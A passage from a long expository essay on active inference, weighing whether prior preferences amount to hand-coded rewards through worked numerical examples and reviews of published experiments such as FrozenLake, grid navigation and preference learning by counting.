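Supporters of active inference argue that evolution supplies a wild animal's expectations. On this account, animals that expected to be well hydrated acted to stay that way, survived and passed the expectation on. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of innate prior beliefs, and says that experience can shape others. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, uses the term "first priors" for innate expectations about the body's normal condition. These can't give way to evidence as ordinary beliefs do, because a thirsty animal that stopped expecting to be hydrated would have no reason to drink.

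Innate priors are central to the theory's answer to the dark-room problem. If brains try to minimise surprise, an animal should find a dark, silent, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that the objection rests on confusing two quantities. H(s) is the unpredictability of the sensations alone, which a dark room minimises. H(s|m) is the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with a particular model, m.

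For example, suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01. Every dark moment then has a surprise of 4.6 nats, even if the room never changes. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise is only 0.01 nats. Friston points out that such animals exist.

Thornton, the information theorist, answers that if an agent can have any model, almost any behaviour will count as reducing surprise. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match, each with its own way of assigning probabilities. All four see a pink blob, which is an elephant on the pitch. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of it. Another does nothing. A third wanders off and finds a tartan flag whose pattern it considers more probable. The fourth realises that the blob is an elephant and flees.

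Friston replies that evolution, or a camera designer, would select the best robot. Clark, the philosopher, objects that "best" only has meaning relative to a job, and the free energy account doesn't specify one. Friston answers that the job is to keep free energy low over time, which amounts to continuing to exist. That may be enough to explain animals, but it isn't enough for an engineer who wants a camera to film football, because the camera could continue to exist without filming it.

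Friston's reply answers the dark-room objection, because an animal with the right priors will leave the room. But the explanation of what the animal seeks then depends mostly on those priors. If evolution supplies them, they come from the genome, as Byrnes thinks innate drives do.

Seth and colleagues offer a different answer to the dark room problem. An agent that minimises expected free energy looks for information, so it will explore even if this temporarily increases its prediction errors. In the food example, an animal with no preference between food and no food would have C = 0.5 for each. Both dispensers would then score 0.693 and the lamp would score 0, so the animal would look at the lamp. Curiosity would get it out of the dark room but would not make it seek food.

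In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, likewise, an agent that minimises free energy acts to reach particular outcomes only if it has preferences. Without them, it just comes to have beliefs that fit its surroundings. This agrees with the second step of the inference to a hand-coded reward, that predictions alone do not rank outcomes.

### Wanting without expecting

In December 2024, Byrnes updated *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* with the objection that people can want something without expecting it, and the reverse. Someone who buys a lottery ticket wants to win but expects to lose. Byrnes considers this common-sense fact deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference, and says he has never seen a reply that made sense to him. Krupnik describes a related objection from Klein, that an agent's prediction that it will be in some state doesn't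 explain why it would act on the prediction rather than revise it.

The objection fails if the agent has two distributions, a forecast of what will happen under each plan and a target for what it wants to happen. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, separates the two and stresses that preferences are not part of the model that predicts observations. Older papers often wrote both as P(o), which made them easy to confuse. If the animal in the food example could only go right, its forecast would give food a probability of 0.3, while its target would still give food 0.881.

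Byrnes's objection is stronger against the mountain car agent, which had only one set of expectations and so could not aim for the top of the hill without also predicting that it would get there.

This reply makes it harder to explain goals as a kind of prediction. The target distribution consists of probabilities, as predictions often do, but no observation could show it to be inaccurate. Supporters often play down the difference. *Hierarchical Active Inference* treats the value of an outcome as part of prior beliefs, with no separate representation. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) address the worry that the mathematics has no term for desire, and argue that the theory is still compatible with everyday talk of beliefs and desires. Unlike A, B and D, C ranks outcomes, whatever one calls it, and it may even be a reward function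 in another notation.

### Whether predicting and acting need different algorithms

Byrnes had already argued in the original 2023 post that active inference wrongly combines two problems: changing predictions to match the world, and changing the world to match predictions. In the first, which he calls supervised learning, the senses immediately show what a failed prediction should have been, so the brain can correct its model in detail. In the second, which he calls reinforcement learning, a failed action doesn't show which other action would have worked, so the brain has to try things out. He says a single equation can cover both problems, but they need different algorithms.

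Leventov accepts that brains almost always implement perception and action selection separately, at least in part. He argues that studying the combined system is still useful, just as researchers study how the two competing networks in a generative adversarial network behave together. He also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that perception exists to guide action, which would make it a mistake to study predictive learning in isolation. His reply doesn't address the objection about wanting and expecting, which Byrnes added later.

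Both have a point, and which matters more depends partly on the size of the problem. The rat in the maze simulation had a good model and only ten plans to consider, so it could score every plan rather than learn how to act by trial and error. But the number of plans grows exponentially, as Champion and colleagues note, and four actions over ten steps give more than a million. An agent in a realistic world can't score them all, so it must search selectively or learn which actions tend to work. If it learns, it faces the problem that Byrnes describes.

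Either way, the agent needs something to rank the results of its actions. If Byrnes is right, the brain has a separate algorithm for learning what to do, and that algorithm would still need C or a reward. This objection therefore matters more to how the brain learns than to whether engineers must specify what the agent seeks.

Byrnes also finds the language of active inference unhelpful. To work out what happens if a thermostat sticks, or if two thermostats control one heater, an engineer would do better to think about feedback than to describe a thermostat as "predicting" a steady temperature and using the heater to make the prediction come true. Similarly, Byrnes thinks it is more useful to describe a lizard that moves between warm and cool places as a reinforcement learner.

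Leventov responds that control theory suits devices that people design but is a less complete guide to brains or trained neural networks. He sees no reason to treat reinforcement learning as the normal description of the lizard, and says scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts what it does. He cites DishBrain, an experiment in which cultured neurons played Pong, as a case that active inference helps explain. Even so, he considers active inference "doomed" as a fully general theory of agency, because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent whole.

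### When designers fix the preferences in advance

In the version of active inference with a fixed C, the preferences come from outside the learner. Evolution would supply them in animals, and designers would supply them in a machine. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* describes preferences linked to survival, such as being full and not starving, as probably hardwired, although other goals may change. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) describe an agent completely by two models, one for its predictions and one for its preferences. They consider it a safety advantage that the agent's goals can be "explicitly encoded in the world model by the user".

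The preferences can also be changed separately from the rest of the world model, even though Da Costa and colleagues place them inside it. If an engineer swapped the two numbers in the food example, so that C(food) was 0.119, the score for going left would rise to 1.727 and the score for going right would fall to 0.727. The animal would then prefer the dispenser that usually gave it nothing, but it would still know the odds at both dispensers and what the lamp meant.

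Three things could make such a change harder in practice, and the first is habit. Suppose a learned habit made the animal nine times as likely to go left as right before it scored either plan. With γ = 1, the new scores favour going right by a factor of only 2.7, so it would still go left more than three times as often as right. Old habits would persist after the preferences changed, much as an actor-critic learner's old values persist after a change in reward.

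The second is a mathematical constraint that Champion and colleagues identify. Theorists often assume that the likelihood the agent uses for prediction, A, also links its preferred situations to its preferred observations. This limits which preferences are valid. In the food example, no place offers food more than 80% of the time, so no mixture of places could produce it 88.1% of the time, and C(food) = 0.881 would violate the assumption. An engineer could still calculate the scores, but some of the standard ways of writing expected free energy would no longer follow from one another. To keep them all, the engineer would have to check new preferences against the world model.

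Third, how hard a preference is to specify depends on what it is about. An engineer can assign a probability to food if the machine has a food sensor, but no sensor detects honesty, so a preference for honesty is hard to specify for the same reason as a Thought Assessor for dishonesty. The difficulty grows as the machine learns more concepts of its own, because the engineers can't list those concepts in advance.

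When C is fixed, the preferences are also engineer-specified, because engineers choose them and the system can't change them. Other versions of active inference let an agent learn its preferences. The fixed version supports the weak reading of the hand-coded reward inference and most of the strong one. Engineers would have to write a component that ranks outcomes, and they could replace it without rebuilding the world model, but they wouldn't call it a reward function.

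The main difference in what engineers would have to write concerns curiosity. Byrnes expects them to include a curiosity drive in the reward function, whereas in active inference the search for information follows from the formula for expected free energy. Engineers would still control how much curiosity mattered through the utilities they chose. With utilities of 1 for food and −1 for no food, which give the preferences in the example, the animal chooses the lamp over any dispenser that delivers food less than about 35% of the time. With utilities of 3 and −3, as in the maze simulation, it would choose the lamp only if the dispenser delivered food less than about 12% of the time.

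## Is a prior preference a reward under another name?

A single formula converts any reward function into prior preferences for an active inference agent. The resulting agent has the same goals as a reward maximiser, but it may behave differently because its objective also includes gaining information.

### The conversion formula

A reward maximiser ranks plans by their expected reward. An active inference agent ranks them by the expected value of ln C(o) plus the information they should yield. For both agents to prefer the same outcomes by the same margins, ln C(o) has to equal the reward minus some constant k:

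ln C(o) = r(o) − k

Taking the exponential of both sides gives C(o) = exp(r(o)) / exp(k). The probabilities in C must add up to 1, so exp(k) must equal the sum of exp(r) over all the outcomes:

C(o) = exp(r(o)) / Σ exp(r)

Suppose food earns a reward of 2 and no food earns 0. Then exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, so C(food) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.881 and C(no food) = 0.119. These are the preferences of the animal that could go left, go right or look at a lamp. It had an 80% chance of food on the left and 30% on the right, so its expected reward was 1.6 on the left and 0.6 on the right, a difference of 1.0. The expected log preferences were −0.527 and −1.527, which also differ by 1.0.

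The constant k is ln 8.39, or 2.127. It lowers every plan's score by the same amount, so it can't change their order. For the same reason, rewards of 1 and −1, or of 102 and 100, produce the same preferences as 2 and 0.

A prior preference can also be converted into a reward, since ln C(o) is a reward function. The one awkward case is an outcome with a preference of zero, which becomes a reward of minus infinity. A plan with any chance of that outcome would be infinitely bad, so if every plan carried such a chance, the agent could not choose between them.

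Active inference researchers have used the formula for years. For example, *A formal model of interpersonal inference* models an agent's goals as a function of the returns it can earn. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) show that the expected free energy of a situation equals a term for the next step plus the expected free energy of the situation after it. The values a critic learns have the same structure, so a standard reinforcement learning program could learn from ln C(o) plus an information term instead of a reward. Shin and colleagues conclude that choosing an agent's preferences is the same problem as designing a reward.

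Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, still distinguish prior preferences from rewards by their source. They argue that in reinforcement learning, reward is a signal from the environment, whereas in active inference the creature itself makes an outcome rewarding. That distinction holds for a video game that awards points, but it does not separate active inference from Byrnes's model, in which the animal's own hypothalamus and brainstem compute the reward.

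### The price of information

The table compares a reward maximiser that looks only one step ahead with two active inference agents. Higher numbers are better for the reward maximiser but worse for the other two.

| Action | Expected reward (food = 2) | G with rewards of 2 and 0 | G with rewards of 4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1.6 | 0.527 | 0.818 |
| Go right | 0.6 | 1.527 | 2.818 |
| Look at the lamp | 0 | 1.434 | 3.325 |

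The reward maximiser ranks looking last, because the lamp provides no food. With the same rewards, the active inference agent ranks looking above going right. Doubling the rewards doubles every number in the reward maximiser's column and leaves the order unchanged. For the active inference agent, doubling the rewards moves looking to last place, because the food matters twice as much while the lamp still provides only 0.693 nats of information.

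Wei (2024) gives the general rule in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. If an engineer multiplies every reward by λ before converting it into a prior preference, the agent ranks plans by expected reward plus 1/λ times the information gained. Doubling the rewards therefore halves the value of one bit of information to the animal, from a 35% chance of food to a 17% chance. As λ grows without limit, the weight on information approaches zero and the agent maximises expected reward alone.

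A reward maximiser can also give up immediate reward for information if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the animal can visit one of two places tomorrow, and the lamp shows which of them will have food. Looking at the lamp earns nothing today and 2 tomorrow. If the animal goes left or right today instead, it has to guess tomorrow and expects to earn 1 then. Going left therefore has an expected total of 1.6 + 1 = 2.6, and going right has 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. A reward maximiser that considers both days ranks the actions in the same order as the first active inference agent.

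If a lamp's colour revealed something with no bearing on food, the reward maximiser would give that information no value. The active inference agent would still value it at 0.693, provided its model included what the lamp revealed.

Sajid and colleagues see an advantage in active inference needing no separate setting to balance curiosity against reward, though they acknowledge that the confidence of the agent's priors plays a similar role. In the food example, the size of the rewards sets this balance. An engineer might choose that size without realising that it affects curiosity, whereas a reward designer who adds a curiosity bonus has to choose its weight explicitly.

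### When a gamble beats a certainty

The conversion can also change what counts as information. In the food example, the animal learned nothing from seeing whether a dispenser released food, because the hidden state of the world in its model didn't include the result. If an engineer instead defined the state as "has food" or "has no food", the animal would be uncertain about the state until it saw the result, so seeing the result would count as gaining information.

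Going left now scores 0.527 − 0.500 = 0.027. A dispenser that always gave food would score 0.127, which is worse, because its result would be certain. The animal would therefore go left to the unreliable dispenser, and it would most prefer one that worked 88.1% of the time, exactly matching C. An agent that simply maximised expected reward would choose the reliable dispenser. With rewards of 4 and 0, the scores are 0.318 for going left and 0.018 for the reliable dispenser, so the animal would choose the reliable one.

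Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found a related problem in a working system. Their agents had to learn to cross a nine-square grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. They had four moves, which allowed 256 plans, six of which reached the goal. The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft one spread it out according to distance from that square. Some agents had the same preference at every step, while others had "goal shaping", a different preference for each step that marked out a route.

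The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. All ten agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on. Those with soft, shaped preferences took longer and occasionally failed. Without shaping, success rates rose, dropped sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. But the unshaped agents explored more, found all six routes and learned more about how the grid worked.

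The unshaped agents sometimes scored plans that would fail above plans that would succeed. For example, suppose C gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar route passes through three other squares, with a penalty of 4.6 each, before reaching the goal, with a penalty of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried another plan, it may predict that every square is equally likely at each step. This uncertainty reduces the penalty to 1.9 per step, or 7.6 over four steps, so the agent prefers the unfamiliar plan. If the agent used ln C as an ordinary reward, the unfamiliar plan's penalty would be 16.4 and the agent would take the familiar route.

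Torresan and colleagues point out that this mistake is also useful, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar plan learns where it leads. Other parts of their algorithm limited the harm it did, for instance by combining many plans before choosing each move. The researchers write that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Soft preferences resemble a reward that gives partial credit along the way, and goal shaping resembles the common practice of adding rewards for intermediate steps. The task was tiny, but designers would face the same choices in a larger one.

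### Planning more than one step ahead

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove that an active inference agent is Bellman optimal under certain conditions. This means that no other way of choosing actions has a higher expected reward, whatever situation the agent is in and however many steps remain. They assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world, and they multiply the rewards by a factor β before converting them into the agent's prior preference, C. As β grows, C concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward.

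In this limit, the standard version of active inference is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further. This version scores fixed sequences of actions, so it doesn't account for the agent choosing later actions based on what happens first.

Suppose an animal has to choose a door and then press a button. The first door leads at random to one of two rooms. In one room the red button always gives food, and in the other the green button does. The second door leads to a room where either button gives food 60% of the time. An animal that takes the first door can see which room it is in, press the correct button and always eat. But a fixed plan to take the first door and press red works only half the time, and so does a fixed plan to take the first door and press green. An agent that compares fixed sequences by their expected reward will therefore choose the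 second door.

A newer version called sophisticated inference solves this by planning backwards. It works out the best final action for every situation that could arise, then the best action before that, and so on to the present. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, this coincides with backward induction, so the agent is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps. If the agent can't observe the state of the world directly, the result also requires it to draw exactly the right conclusions from its observations. Published versions generally use approximations, so how much reward they collect depends on how good the approximations are.

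The proofs depend on making β infinitely large, which also removes nearly all of the agent's curiosity. Da Costa and colleagues find that curiosity then only breaks ties between plans that would earn the same reward. They have shown that active inference includes reward maximisation as an extreme case, which is weaker than showing that ordinary active inference agents maximise reward.

With more modest preferences, curiosity can partly make up for planning in fixed sequences. In the example with the doors, the first door gains credit for showing the animal which room it is in, which can change the animal's choice. Wei proves more generally that the information term lowers the upper limit on how much reward the standard agent can lose compared with the best possible agent. This doesn't guarantee a smaller loss in any particular task, and the proof assumes that every step provides at least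 2 nats of information, nearly three times what the lamp provides. Sophisticated inference already takes later observations into account, so Wei warns that adding the information term to it could make an agent gather more information than it needs.

### A direct comparison on a frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues compared the two approaches on a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test for reinforcement learning programs. The agent moves around a nine-square grid looking for a Frisbee. The Frisbee is on one of two squares and a hole is on the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches the Frisbee or the hole, or after 15 moves. The agent scores 100 for finding the Frisbee.

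The researchers first gave the active inference agent log preferences of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole. They compared it with a Bayesian reinforcement learner, which tracks its uncertainty about rewards and about the effects of its actions, and with Q-learning, a simpler method that learns a value for each action in each square. The table shows average scores over 200 runs of 500 episodes. In the second test, the Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times.

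| Agent | Frisbee stays in place | Frisbee and hole swap |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |

The gap in the second test comes from the agents' world models, so it is weaker evidence for active inference than it looks. The active inference agent's model already included the two possible arrangements of the lake, so after a single bad episode it could infer that they had switched. The Bayesian learner's model did not include them, so it had to unlearn what it had learned about where the reward was. Sajid and colleagues accept that a reinforcement learner with explicit beliefs about the arrangement might do as well.

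A further test is more relevant to whether preferences are rewards. The researchers chose several reward functions and set the active inference agent's preferences to match each one. For instance, a reward of −100 became a log preference of −ln 5, or about −1.6. They then ran 100 agents of each kind for 100 episodes.

| Frisbee | Hole | Other squares | Bayesian learner: score (moves) | Active inference: score (moves) |
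|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 0 | 99.77 (3.02) | 99.52 (3.03) |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.74 (3.00) | 99.50 (3.07) |
| 100 | −100 | −10 | 99.79 (3.01) | 99.58 (3.00) |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | 99.89 (3.00) | 99.47 (3.00) |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 (15) | 0 (15) |

The two agents behaved almost identically. When they were given only a penalty for the hole, both avoided the two squares where it might be, so neither ever found the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues describe this similarity as an implicit equivalence that holds when one treats preferences as a reward function.

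The lake was unlikely to show much difference between the two approaches. They should differ in curiosity, and once an agent knows where the Frisbee is, it has little left to be curious about. Sajid and colleagues say that the lake doesn't represent all environments, and that a maze containing a source of noise might reveal a difference between the agents. They also ran versions with no preferences, in which the agents had to explore or acquire their own.

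### Keeping value outside the world model

A third approach, control as inference, uses the mathematics of probability but keeps rewards. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares it with active inference. In control as inference, the designer adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether a step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward, so higher rewards make "yes" more likely. The agent then assumes the variable is "yes" and infers which actions probably led to it.

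In the food example, the designer would first subtract 2 from both rewards so that no probability exceeded 1. Food would then be optimal with probability 1, and no food with probability exp(−2), or 0.135. In a simple version, the probability of each plan is proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so the animal would go left 64% of the time, go right 23% and look at the lamp 13%. The active inference agent with γ = 1 looked at the lamp 23% of the time because it valued the information, whereas this animal would look only by chance.

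The imaginary variable is attached to the world model but does not alter it. If the rewards changed, the agent would still make the same predictions about dispensers and lamps. According to Millidge and colleagues, active inference instead builds value into the world model, biasing it towards predicting that the agent will get what it wants.

How far this criticism applies depends on how engineers build the agent. It applies to the mountain car, whose predictions and goal shared the same learned numbers, but less well to a program that stores C separately and makes its forecasts from A and B alone, as in the food example. Millidge and colleagues also describe a variant that puts value in A, the part that predicts observations. In fully observed tasks this variant has the same objective as control as inference, but it no longer accurately predicts what the agent will see. Two agents can therefore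 pursue the same goal even though an engineer could easily change it in only one of them.

### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

An observer who can only watch an agent act may be unable to tell its beliefs from its goals. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, from December 2025, describes a formula that covers several theories of choice. The probability of choosing an option x is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(−γL(x)), where p₀ is a prior and L is a loss. Suppose γ is 1 and an animal goes left 88.1% of the time. The formula gives this result if the animal has equal priors for both sides and a loss that is 2 higher for the right, but also if it has equal losses and a prior of 0.881 for the left.

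The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, makes this problem more general. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Under the theorem, every admissible rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and loss function. *What is value* notes that there may be more than one such combination.

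Ann and Bob are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Ann thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and rates the unpleasantness of getting wet at 4. Bob thinks the chance is 10% but rates the unpleasantness at 20. The expected unpleasantness is 2 for both, so both will carry an umbrella whenever the nuisance of carrying it is less than 2. Someone who saw only these decisions couldn't tell Ann from Bob.

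Supporters of active inference use the theorem to treat costs as priors. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* does so for the costs that evolution gives an animal. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* applies the theorem to a class of neural networks and finds that minimising their cost function is equivalent to minimising free energy under some model. But if costs can always be treated as priors, doing so is no evidence that a brain stores its goals as expectations. Reinforcement learning theorists face the same problem when they describe the same behaviour in terms of reward.

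More evidence can sometimes settle the matter. If a trusted forecast convinces both people that the chance of rain is 90%, Ann will accept a nuisance of up to 3.6 and Bob one of up to 18. The observer could then work out how bad rain would be for each of them, but only by knowing how the forecast changed their beliefs.

Despite the theorem, engineers can separate goals from knowledge in a machine whose code they can read. Suppose one program stores Ann's two numbers and another stores Bob's. The programs behave alike, but an engineer can open either file, read the chance of rain, and change the penalty for getting wet without changing that chance. The same is true of an active inference program with a separate table for C. Whatever the table is called, the engineer can check whether it is separate from the program's knowledge by changing C and seeing whether the forecasts stay the same.

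A third program might store only the limit of 2, which combines its belief and its cost in one number. It would make the same decisions as the others, but after a new forecast nobody could tell from its code whether to raise the limit to 3.6 or to 18. Learned habits and the weights of a neural network trained to act can combine beliefs and costs in the same way. An engineer could find the reward function in the training code and still be unable to tell which of the finished network's weights represented its goals.

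## Predictive theories in which preferences are learned or spread through the model

Fixing an agent's prior preferences in advance is much like writing a reward function. In some predictive systems, though, nobody fixes the preferences. The agent may start out indifferent and learn preferences from its own experience or from an expert's behaviour. Or it may have no separate table of preferences, and its goals are part of its predictions about the world, as in the mountain car example. These designs are the best evidence that a brain-like AI could do without a hand-coded reward.

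### Learning preferences by counting

The simplest way for an agent to learn its prior preference, C, is to count how often it meets each outcome and divide each count by the total. The counts usually start at 1, so the agent initially has no preference among outcomes.

Suppose an agent starts with counts of (1, 1) for outcomes A and B, so C gives each a probability of 0.5. After the agent observes A eight times, the counts are (9, 1) and C(A) is 0.9. Under the formula that converts preferences into rewards, the reward for A is now higher than the reward for B by ln 9, or about 2.2. The calculation doesn't depend on whether A is good for the agent, so if A were hunger and B a full stomach, the agent would learn to prefer hunger after eight hungry days.

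The preference also reinforces itself, because an agent that prefers A will arrange to meet it more often. Suppose each new outcome is A with probability C(A), a process known as Pólya's urn. C(A) eventually settles, but if the counts started at (1, 1), it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Luck in the first few encounters can therefore leave two identical agents in identical surroundings with opposite preferences.

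Da Costa and colleagues describe a kind of reward learning in active inference that also uses counts, but the preferences over observations stay fixed. The agent counts how often each situation produces each observation. It learns which tree bears fruit this way, but somebody still has to supply its preference for fruit.

### Agents that came to prefer holes and walls

Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested preference learning on the same frozen lake task they had used to compare active inference with reinforcement learning. An agent that had no preferences and could not learn any found the Frisbee about half the time and fell into the hole about as often. It had no reason to favour either, since finding one reveals where the other is.

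The researchers then let agents learn preferences from counts that all started at 1. An agent that fell into the hole stayed there, observing it until its 15 moves ran out, so it soon came to prefer holes. Agents that happened to reach the Frisbee came to prefer Frisbees in the same way. When agents also had to learn what each square contained, they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

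The researchers write that such an agent concludes "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They count this as a success because active inference requires only that an agent keep up a consistent pattern of behaviour. They accept that a designer who wanted the agent to find the Frisbee would disagree.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, used a larger lake of 256 squares and a neural network that learned from images. They trained the network's world model by having the agent explore, then froze the model and ran 50 episodes in which only the preferences could change. Some agents counted the situations they had been in, as the world model classified them. Others counted readings of the old reward signal, which they could still observe although it no longer had any value attached.

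When the lake stayed the same, agents that counted situations kept to a small area and became steadily more certain of their preference for it. When the researchers rearranged the lake every 20 steps, these agents explored much more. When the lake changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences, heading straight for one of two preferred places. Agents that counted reward readings mostly came to prefer neutral squares, because most of the lake was neutral.

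The researchers also built a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles, and rearranged the tiles from time to time. Both kinds of agent came to prefer looking at the walls, although nobody had rewarded this or planned for it. An agent that started beside a wall stayed there. The researchers attributed the preference partly to how quickly the agents built up counts for walls, which they saw constantly.

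These preferences were separable from the world model, since they formed while it stayed frozen, and deleting the accumulated counts turned the agents back into consistent explorers. Writing in a chosen preference would be harder than deleting an unwanted one, because the network had learned its own categories for situations and no entry in the table was labelled "grey wall".

However, no engineer specified the preferences. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues call this both an advantage and a limitation, because the designer gives up the one clear way of telling the agent what to do. They advise against using the method where people need control, such as in autonomous vehicles, unless someone first establishes precise preferences under supervision.

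Preference learning has remained uncommon in later work. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues wrote that designers must specify preferences in advance because active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, though they cited two exceptions. The evidence for learned preferences comes mostly from small simulated worlds.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) describes a complication for separability in simulated agents with several bodily needs. Giving one need more weight in an agent's preferences changed what the agent learned about its own body, even though the learning rule did not include preferences. An agent that prioritised one need visited a narrower range of bodily states, so its estimates for the other needs stayed close to their starting values. Engineers could replace such an agent's preferences without editing its world model, but the world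 model would then develop differently.

### Preferences copied from an expert

An agent can also acquire preferences from someone else's behaviour. For each of three standard control tasks, including the mountain car, Shin and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs. They trained a neural network to predict the expert's next observation from the current one. The agent used this prediction as its prior preference, so in every situation it preferred whatever the expert would have brought about.

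On the mountain car task, where the car must first back away from its goal, an agent with a hand-written preference for the goal position learned very little. An agent with learned preferences did about as well as a program that directly copied the expert's actions. Direct copying worked better on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

The new agent's preference for backing up the far slope came from the experts, without anyone writing it in. Those experts were trained reinforcement learning agents from a public collection called RL Baselines Zoo. Programmers had written the rewards that trained them, so the content of the new agent's preferences came indirectly from a hand-coded reward. If the expert were a person, the content would come from that person's habits and aims, much as a language model learns preferences from human text. Engineers would choose whom to record, but they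 wouldn't have to know what that person wanted or be able to put it into code.

Preferences learned this way also partly reflect facts about the world. The expert backs up the slope because its engine is too weak to drive straight up. With a stronger engine, the direct route would be faster, but the agent would still prefer the detour because its table doesn't separate the expert's goal of reaching the top from the engine's limits.

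### Whether predictions can do the work of desires

The agents that learn C still have a C, but a more radical view is that the brain has nothing like it. Most philosophers of action accept some version of the Humean theory of motivation, in which an action needs both a belief and a desire. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish the two by what should happen when a mental state doesn't match the world. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire motivates the agent to change the world. If the brain contains only predictions, an engineer who copied it would find no separate component for desires.

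Andy Clark, the philosopher in the dark-room dialogue, proposes that predictions can also motivate action. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) illustrates this kind of account with a morning coffee. Wanting coffee is predicting that one is drinking it. Because the prediction is false, it creates an error, which one removes by making coffee. A prediction's precision, the weight the brain gives it relative to sensory evidence, turns it into a motive. On Clark's account, hunger, thirst and changing circumstances shift precision from one prediction to another. He thinks some of the predictions that keep people alive are innate, but accepts that these can't explain everything people want.

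In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Colin Klein argues that attempts to explain motivation by prediction alone either fit the evidence badly or require an impossible amount of computation. He also makes a simpler objection, that an agent could revise a failed prediction instead of acting to make it true. The obvious answer is that the brain holds some predictions too firmly to revise them.

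Junker and colleagues describe Klein's reply, which uses the example of a thirsty person who learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist evidence, or a few days of thirst without water would erase it, but it must also change at once when the water turns out to be unsafe. The brain could add an exception for contaminated water, but it would then need one for every other situation that might arise. If a creature's desires are separate from its predictions, it only has to stop wanting that water.

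Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds a problem about speed. In the standard theory, the signals that travel up through the brain carry only prediction errors. Suppose someone opens the front door and finds an elephant in the living room. If the signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain has to keep guessing what is there. If the signal is rich enough to identify the elephant, the brain might as well have sent a description of the elephant. Guessing is too slow when a lion is approaching. A direct circuit, such as the one that makes a mouse run from an approaching bird, avoids the delay.

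Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state can't be both a belief and a desire. Precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence. Suppose a hand is resting 30 centimetres from a mug, and the brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug. With 90% of the weight on the prediction, the brain estimates that the hand is 27 centimetres closer to the mug than it is. With 10%, the estimate is only 3 centimetres out, but the prediction hardly pushes the hand towards the mug. Yet people can watch their hand as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for speakers, who monitor and correct their own speech as they talk.

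Yon and colleagues also point to addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which what people want can differ from what they expect. Some people with addictions crave a drug they expect not to enjoy, and some people with OCD feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect.

Like Byrnes's objection about wanting without expecting, these objections count against designs with a single set of expectations, such as the mountain car, but are much weaker against active inference with a separate C. Junker and colleagues argue that this version is Humean, even if its supporters describe it differently. They imagine an agent that prefers red and lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue in A, the part of its model that predicts observations, while C still encodes its preference for red.

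Preference learning by counting would undo this. If the agent started with counts of 9 for red and 1 for blue, then after it saw blue 80 times, its preference for red would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, and it would now prefer blue because it had learned to expect blue. Junker and colleagues say that a Humean agent needs independent rules for updating its beliefs and its desires, and updating both by counting encounters hardly meets that requirement.

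Kiverstein and colleagues defend a theory in which preferences are more widely spread. They extend "first priors", the innate expectations about the body's normal condition, to the habits and skills a person builds up over a lifetime, from drinking coffee to practising a trade. They argue that a large prediction error has to matter to a person to move them to act, and that it matters because it threatens the body or way of life they are maintaining. On this view, much of what people want comes from experience and culture, and no part of the brain contains a list of it. It is less clear what a machine would be maintaining, since it has no body temperature to regulate and would first have to acquire a way of life.

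### Bodily regulation in the cortex

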